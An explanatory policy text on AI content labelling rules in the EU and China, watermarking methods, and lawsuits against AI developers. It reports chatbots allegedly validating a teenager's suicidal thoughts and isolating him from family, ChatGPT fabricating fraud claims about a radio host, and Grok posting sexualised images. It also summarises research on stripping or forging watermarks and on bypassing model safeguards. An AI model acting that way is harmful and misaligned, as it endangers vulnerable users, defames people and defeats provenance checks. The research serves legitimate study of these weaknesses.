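China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, and the EU has since 2 August 2026. Labelling rules burden platforms less than a right over one's own likeness does, because the content stays online with a notice that AI made it. They are therefore easier to defend than bans, although American courts have also objected to some disclosure duties.

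### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the EU's duties. Some fall on the provider, the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and others on the deployer, who uses one professionally.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
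| Visibly label deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

A chatbot's provider must tell people by the start of the conversation that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. A line in the terms of use is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The law can authorise police to use undisclosed chatbots in investigations, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still be disclosed.

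The marking duty does not apply to source code, very short outputs or standard editing. Under the guidelines, software can remove red-eye, translate an article or colour a black-and-white photograph without marking the result. But it must mark a summary of an article or a photograph in which it has replaced someone's face.

Viewers must be able to notice a deepfake label without any special tool, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In its guidelines, the Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is can therefore be a deepfake, while a video of mice arguing about cheese is not. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court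 of Justice could adopt a narrower reading.

Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional get lighter treatment. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in the closing credits (DLA Piper, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency*, 2026). Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris could probably have carried a discreet notice under this rule, whereas California's disclaimer would have filled the screen. But if a work also informs the public, the ordinary label applies.

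Published text needs a label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics or health. Even then, the publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling. This exception suits newspapers, but outsiders will find it hard to verify that a text qualifies. The EU's code of practice requires publishers to document their review procedures but not each review, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

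Like the EU's ban on using AI to undress people, the labelling duty does not apply to people acting privately. It also does not apply to platforms that only distribute other people's content. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act does not penalise a platform for deleting a mark when someone uploads a picture. The Digital Services Act may require the largest platforms to act on deceptive AI content.

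The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). That is less than half the maximum for breaking the EU's ban on undressing tools. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, as they do for that ban. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that much will depend on how well member states fund their authorities.

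### Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

Companies have three main ways to make AI content detectable.

The first is signed metadata. When software generates a picture, it writes a record into the file stating that AI made it. It then hashes the picture and the record together and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has since altered the picture. The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. IPTC (2026), a news-industry standards body that builds on C2PA, argues that no other technology meets the EU code's description of signed metadata.

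Signed metadata can carry a lot of information, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the image but not the metadata. A valid signature also proves only who signed, not that the picture is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its camera-signing service after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it had not taken.

An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. For a picture, the software slightly changes many pixels in a way that people do not notice but a matching detector can recognise. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it usually copies the watermark too.

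The third method, fingerprinting, leaves the content unchanged. The provider stores a hash of each output and compares suspicious files against those hashes, much as platforms match known intimate images. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, but the provider has to maintain a database covering everything its system produces, and someone with a suspicious file has to know which provider's database to check.

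### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark alters the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely cited method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary is "green". The software then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. (Real systems count tokens, which are often parts of words.)

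A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, the expected number is 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays by chance, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green words, the text is this many standard deviations above the average:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

A human text would score this high only about once in 70,000 times, so for one suspicious article the score is strong evidence that a person didn't write it. But if an examination board ran the test on ten million honest essays, it would wrongly flag well over a hundred of them.

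The same proportion is much weaker evidence in a short text. If 13 of 20 words are green, z is only 1.3, and chance produces such a result about one time in eight. Paraphrasing also weakens the evidence. If rewriting reduces the count from 130 to 110 in 200 words, z falls to 1.4. The method also requires that the model have a choice of words, which it may not have when quoting a poem or writing a line of code. Anthropic does not watermark Claude's code "where an exact output is required", according to Information Age, though it may watermark the comments.

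### What signatories of the EU code promise

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but does not specify which marks to use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* provides the details. Independent experts wrote it and published the final version on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the code adequate, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the guidelines suggest comparing their measures with the code.

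The code generally requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single mark is good enough. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Fingerprints are optional. Providers also promise to keep existing metadata when a user feeds marked content into their system, to forbid users from removing marks, and not to sell tools for removing them.

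Providers must also offer a way to detect their hidden marks, which are useless to anyone who cannot read them. Detection is normally free, but a service with fewer than a million monthly users may charge someone who makes an unreasonable number of requests. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get free access. Providers may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because those detectors are less reliable. PPC Land reported that Anthropic had not released a public detector or given a date for one when it described its watermarks for Claude.

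A fact-checker may currently need to try several companies' detectors in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.

Deployers promise to place a label where people will see it at once, such as the top corner of a picture, and to start audio recordings with a spoken notice. In long or live videos, they should repeat the label for people who join late. The code includes a free EU icon with the letters "AI", in versions for generated and modified content. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icon better when an explicit word such as "modified" appeared beside it.

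By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them as suppliers of AI systems, models or marking tools, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The list does not include xAI, the image company Midjourney or ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden call. These three companies may still comply in other ways, but regulators will have to examine their methods individually.

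### China's duties for platforms and users

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* come from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies. They extend rules from 2023 and require both visible and hidden labels. An accompanying national standard sets out the details. The characters of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side. A video needs a label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio recording can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

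The hidden label goes in the file's metadata. It records that the content is synthetic, along with the name or code of the service that made it and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

China's rules differ most from the EU's in what happens when someone uploads the file. The platform must check the metadata and sort the content into three categories:

- It is confirmed as AI-generated if the metadata contains a hidden label.
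- It is possibly AI-generated if there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made it.
- It is suspected to be AI-generated if there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI.

In each case the platform adds a notice that matches the category and records the result in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they publish it, whether or not they are acting professionally. China's rules also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding labels, or providing tools for doing so. The EU's voluntary code includes a similar commitment.

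In China, users can obtain content without a visible label if they ask for it and accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Together with the content number, these records could help investigators trace an anonymous fake to the account that ordered it, but they could also help officials find the author of a satire they dislike. The European Commission, by contrast, told companies not to process information about who created content when they mark it.

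The measures set no fines of their own. Authorities punish violations under other laws and regulations, so the penalty depends on which applies.

The "suspected" category can cover fakes from tools that add no marks, but it relies on detectors that make mistakes. Suppose a platform receives a million unmarked uploads, of which 50,000 are synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine files. The platform would then label 45,000 fakes and 19,000 genuine files as suspected. About three in ten of these labels would be wrong, including some on authentic news footage.

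### How many generators add marks, and what platforms do with them

*Missing the Mark* (2025), by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty began and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38% of them and visible deepfake labels in 18%. The missing marks and labels did not yet break EU law, but they show how much companies had to change. The deadline for systems already on the market passed only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many have met it.

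Marks also get lost before content reaches viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that it was artificial, in the video's description. That same month the publication Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Several of these companies had publicly supported provenance standards, which suggests that voluntary support does not achieve much. China addresses this problem directly by requiring platforms to check uploads, whereas Article 50 largely leaves it to other laws.

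### Whether marks survive editing and deliberate removal

Watermarks generally survive ordinary editing, such as compression or a change of brightness, but deliberate attacks can remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao and colleagues tested RivaGAN, a watermark designed to be resilient. Ordinary distortions removed no more than 3% of the marks, but attacks that used generative AI removed 93% to 99%. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked seven schemes without access to the detectors and reduced the best detection rate to 43%.

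Text watermarks can survive rewriting if there is enough text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that a watermark was still detectable after human paraphrasing, but the detector needed about 800 tokens on average with one false alarm allowed per 100,000. A watermark may therefore still be detectable in a long fake report that has been rewritten, but probably not in a rewritten social media post.

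Attackers can also add a false mark to genuine content. For *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev spent less than $50 querying a watermarked model and learned enough about its watermarking rules to imitate or remove the watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. Imitation may be the greater danger for public debate. If a politician's office could add an AI watermark to a genuine leaked document, a detector's result would seem to confirm that the document was fake. Signed metadata resists this better because a forger would need the company's secret key.

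The marks still have some value despite these results, because most people who share a picture have no reason to attack its watermark, and removal takes some skill and effort. But the results mean that a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real, and that a court should not treat a watermark as conclusive.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels make people more sceptical, but often of content that is true or made by humans. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or people had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false. Participants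 apparently assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely on its own.

This is a drawback for honest publishers. A health agency that uses AI to write an accurate warning may lose some readers' trust by disclosing that use. The EU's exception for reviewed text reduces the problem, as does a label that says "modified" instead of "generated".

Labels may also fail to make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Labeling them as AI-written did not significantly change this effect, although about 95% of readers believed the label about who wrote the message. This is not necessarily a failure, since a good argument is no worse because a machine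 wrote it, but it means the EU's duty to label text will do little against mass-produced propaganda that relies on persuasion rather than false claims.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, each with between 175 and 275 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it, and even people who believed the warning tended to rely on the video when they judged the person's guilt. Labelling a fake confession therefore leaves the victim partly exposed, which is an argument for also removing the most damaging fakes.

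Warnings can also damage trust in genuine footage. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in two survey experiments that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people identify fakes but did make them disbelieve real political videos. Article 50 requires labels on particular items, which should cause less general suspicion but could lead people to assume that anything without a label is real. Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made other false headlines seem more accurate. If AI labels work the same way, honest publishers' compliance could make unlabelled fakes from dishonest publishers more believable.

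### Fakes from tools without marks

The central objection to compulsory labels is that people who want to deceive will use tools that don't add them, and such tools are easy to find. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so anyone who supplies an open-source image generator in the EU must still mark its output. But if the marking runs as a separate step, a user who runs the generator on a private computer can switch it off. Building the watermark into the model would make removal harder. The code's drafters considered requiring this, but their second draft only "encouraged" model developers to do it, according to Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026). The final code did not restore a strict duty. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) had wanted stronger requirements for downloadable models.

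Defenders of labels reply that many deceivers are careless. The magician who cloned Biden's voice used a well-known commercial service rather than look for a tool that was harder to trace. If the audio had carried a watermark that survived the phone line, investigators could have used it to learn on the first day which company to ask. It would not have warned voters, who had no detector. When someone posts a fake anonymously and there are no phone records to follow, a watermark could be the best lead available.

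Labels are also useful to honest people, even if criminals don't cooperate. An advertiser can show which parts of a picture are artificial, and a news agency can screen thousands of submitted images before a person looks at them. Signed metadata from a camera can also help a photographer show where a real photograph came from if its embarrassed subject calls it a deepfake.

The objection is much stronger when the harm does not depend on deception. Grok posted its sexualised pictures from its own account, and viewers could see that AI had made them. A perfect label would not have helped the women in those pictures. The Commission's guidelines accordingly state that a label does not affect whether an image is illegal.

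For deceptive fakes, much depends on whether people can read the marks when they need them. A journalist who receives a video of a minister taking a bribe can already check for C2PA metadata and try several companies' detectors. From February 2027, a single query should cover all the companies that signed the code. If it finds a mark, she will probably not run the story. Otherwise, she will still have to call the minister's office, look for other witnesses and work out where the video came from.

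## Suing AI developers under ordinary liability law

Labels can warn people about synthetic media, but they do not compensate anyone. Someone who blames an AI developer for a death, a false accusation or a sexual image can sue under laws that long predate AI. Americans have been bringing such suits since 2023. By July 2026, families and users had filed about two dozen over conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

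### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that this caused an injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. In product liability, the plaintiff generally has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. The defect can be a flaw in design or manufacture, or a missing warning. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. Defamation requires a false factual statement about an identifiable person, made to someone else. Usually the plaintiff must also show that the speaker was at least negligent and that the statement harmed the person's reputation.

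For deaths and injuries, causation is usually the hardest part to prove. A chatbot's words do harm only through a person who reads them and then acts, and that person may have been ill or unhappy already. A civil court asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 10 people in every 100,000 would have a mental breakdown in a given year anyway, and a badly designed chatbot raises the number to 15. The chatbot has caused five breakdowns, but nobody can tell which five. For any one of the fifteen people, the probability that the chatbot was responsible is:

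5 / 15 ≈ 33%

If ten people would have fallen ill anyway and a chatbot raised the number to fifteen, all fifteen would lose their lawsuits on the statistics alone, because the chatbot caused fewer than half of the illnesses. If it had raised the number to 21, it would have caused more than half, and all 21 would win, including the ten who would have fallen ill without it. Transcripts can improve a plaintiff's chances because they show what the chatbot wrote shortly before the harm.

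### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last messages to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

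In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not rule on whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. One court had rejected a claim against the maker of a video game that allegedly inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son, reasoning that any harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia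 complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content, but not where Garcia complained about the ideas in the conversations.

That line will be hard to apply at trial. Garcia complained that the company, as one of its design choices, programmed its characters with human mannerisms, and a chatbot's mannerisms consist of words.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. They compared it to the dialogue of video game characters, which the Supreme Court has held is protected. Conway said they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they are "at this stage". But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the argument again later.

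Free-speech advocates criticized her reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a civil liberties group, objects that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades and calls her analysis cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, also considers the ruling wrong. A person who asks a chatbot about politics surely has some interest in receiving an uncensored answer, even when a machine wrote it. But even if the output is speech, that does not necessarily mean a company may leave out age checks.

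Under Florida law, a defendant usually has a duty to prevent someone's suicide only if it had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway relied on a broader principle, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present during her child's conversations with the app.

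In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it and similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. It is unclear when they completed the settlement. The suits may have contributed to Character.AI's decision to ban people under 18 from open-ended chats.

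### Raine v. OpenAI and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that the company's answer in November 2025 cited more than 100 prompts directing him to crisis help, alleged misuse, and risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT. The answer also invoked Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services.

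OpenAI can cite the hundred crisis prompts as evidence that its safeguards were working, but a jury might also ask why a product that had detected a crisis so often kept the conversation going.

No court appears to have decided any of this. On 3 February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' suit to eleven others, over the Raines' objection, and stayed them all until a judge was assigned to manage the group (San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). In August the assigned judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordination spares OpenAI from producing the same documents a dozen times and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, but it also made the Raines' suit, the first of its kind against OpenAI, wait for later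 ones.

A separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, may move faster. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state cases proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Duty is harder to establish when the victim never used the product. Families from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia sued OpenAI in April 2026 over a school shooting. They allege that the company was negligent in not alerting the authorities after the shooter's account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. American law does not usually require anyone to report a dangerous stranger. California's supreme court made an exception for psychotherapists in 1976, and the families need a court to accept a similar exception for a chatbot company. In September,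 further plaintiffs alleged that public relations officials had overruled OpenAI's safety team, which had recommended referring the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

If the case reaches discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiffs should be able to find out who is right. Lawsuits can thus reveal information that developers have no duty to report, but only after people have died, and only if the parties do not settle first.

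States that sue AI developers over deceptive marketing can largely avoid the question of what caused a particular death and concentrate on what the company told the public and whether it was true. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Florida had sued in June. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. However, a company can reduce its exposure to such suits by promising less, without making its product any safer.

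### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the plaintiff had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters was not involved in the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his case as apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot.

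Unlike Garcia, this case ended in a judgment, when Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist admitted he had not believed the claim. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was negligent or knew the statement was false.

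Walters had argued that disclaimers should not be enough to avoid liability, comparing OpenAI to a gossip who spreads a story after saying that it might not be true (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). This is a fair objection to treating disclaimers as a general defence. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may believe the answer despite the warning, and the tenant may never learn why he was refused. But Cason did not have to decide such a case, because the only person who read the chatbot's claims about Walters had not believed them.

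### The suits over Grok's sexual images

Causation is much simpler to prove when the harm is the image itself. Grok made the images and often posted them from its own account, so the women who sued xAI do not have to show that Grok's output influenced anyone. They must still prove that xAI, and not just the user who typed the request, is legally responsible.

Courts have so far ruled only on procedure. A federal judge in California let the women sue under pseudonyms because they had reason to fear retaliation (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). A court also refused to pause the proposed class action or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another suit alleges that xAI trained Grok on abusive images Grok had generated, but no court has examined that claim.

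xAI has meanwhile tried to put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. But a user's guilt does not clear the manufacturer, since more than one party can be liable for the same injury. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia, who sued in November, allege that a "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)). If they can prove that, xAI will find it difficult to present the images as misuse.

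### The EU's new product liability rules

European plaintiffs will soon find it easier to sue AI developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Models already on the market generally remain under the old rules, though a substantially modified model can count as a new product.

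Under the revised directive, software, including AI systems, is a product however the supplier delivers it. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the product may change by learning after its release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after release from an update or the lack of a security update.

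Suppose a family in Lyon believes that a chatbot contributed to their daughter's death. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

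If the case is still too technical for the family to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. The duty to disclose evidence is a bigger change for Europe than it would be for the United States, where discovery is already broad. The presumptions may help the fifteen people in the example above less, unless judges accept a 33% probability as "likely".

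The directive compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Walters. A woman whose photo Grok edited to show her in a bikini could claim only if she had suffered medically recognised psychological harm.

European judges may also face Conway's problem. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. The family's lawyers would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the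 advice.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of what the new product rules leave out. It dealt with claims based on fault under national law, such as one by a job applicant whom a recruitment system had rejected because of her sex. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. Industry groups and several governments considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the product rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering it through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. Fault-based claims still depend on national laws, which differ from country to country.

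### Whether liability makes a regulator unnecessary

The economic case for relying on the courts is that a developer who must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it. The developer knows its models better than a regulator and can choose the cheapest effective precaution. It will spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, but not to avoid one of $5 million. Regulators don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and harmless ones reach the market without delay.

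This works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the developer has $10 billion in assets, a court cannot take more than that from it, so its own expected liability is:

1% × $10 billion = $100 million

Now suppose a safeguard that costs $300 million would remove the risk completely. Society would gain $700 million on average, while the developer would lose $200 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it, even if every court worked perfectly. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. If victims could prove causation only half the time, the developer's expected liability would fall further, to $50 million.

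The problem has little effect on the present lawsuits. OpenAI could pay the Raines a very large award, and causation and delay are more serious obstacles in such cases. The problem is also smaller for a company like Google, which could survive losses that would bankrupt a start-up. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to the developers with the fewest assets, and for the largest harms, the ones that most worry people who want new regulators.

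### Strict liability, near misses and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed several remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms without proof that they had been careless. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Judges would then not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model, a question on which experts disagree.

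The law professor John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, objects that strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. A developer would pay for the visible injuries but receive only part of the benefit, because much of it goes to users and to people who never notice it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thinks plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" even under current law. Strict liability also does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay whether or not it was at fault.

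Weil's more original remedy is to award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still has the money. In the example, its expected liability is $900 million too low. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the same flaw will first cause a minor accident with $50 million of damage. The extra award needed to make up the difference is:

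$900 million / 20% = $4.5 billion

The developer could pay the $4.5 billion award out of its $10 billion, and the safeguard would become worth buying. But that award is 90 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the award would be $450 million and would add only $90 million to the expected liability. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and a company facing such an award would have a strong reason to conceal its near misses. Some catastrophes may also come without a smaller accident first.

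Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for damages. An insurer that had to cover the $90 billion the developer cannot pay would charge at least $900 million and would want to inspect the model first. If the safeguard cut the premium by more than $300 million, the developer would buy the safeguard. Without such a discount, insurance could weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents, because an insured company loses less when one happens.

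Insurers are unlikely to sell so much cover, because they price risks from past losses and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. American nuclear operators offer a partial model. They must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if any of them has an accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount. Cover of $16 billion would raise our developer's expected liability, including the insurer's share, from $100 million to $260 million, about a quarter of the expected harm.

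Compulsory insurance also needs a public authority to decide which developers must buy it and how much, and to check that they have. If a developer could not release a model without cover, an insurer's refusal would block the release just as a regulator's would, but the insurer would answer to its shareholders rather than to the public.

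## Voluntary commitments by frontier developers in Britain and the United States

Compulsory insurance and most other protections against harms too large for a court to compensate would require legislation. Britain and the United States have instead mostly asked frontier developers to make voluntary commitments. These can apply before anyone is hurt and do not need a legislature's approval, but governments have few ways to enforce them.

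### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. For example, the medicines regulator would apply them to software that reads X-rays, and the Information Commissioner to a recruitment tool that processes applicants' data. The government decided against both an AI law and a new AI regulator. The principles had no legal force, so regulators could act on them only through powers they already had.

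This works reasonably well for a product with a defined use, but no regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model, much as Ofcom's powers largely did not cover Grok's standalone app. The government saw the difficulty, and in February 2024 it kept the principles but predicted that every country would eventually need legislation, once governments understood the risks better.

### What the AI Security Institute can see

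For frontier models, Britain relied on the AI Safety Institute, a state body with expertise but no legal powers over companies. The government set it up in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and try to get past the model's safeguards. A company may give them access to a model before release, a version without the usual refusals, or details of how its filters work.

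The testing has produced useful evidence. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but it also found progress. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. The testing also benefits companies, because outsiders find flaws that their own staff have missed.

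But the institute cannot demand access to a model, inspect training records, stop a release or make a company fix a flaw. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the institute do so. Cooperation then improved, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Models that a company uses only internally are harder for the institute to reach, because there is no planned release that would lead the company to offer a test.

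### Britain's postponed AI bill

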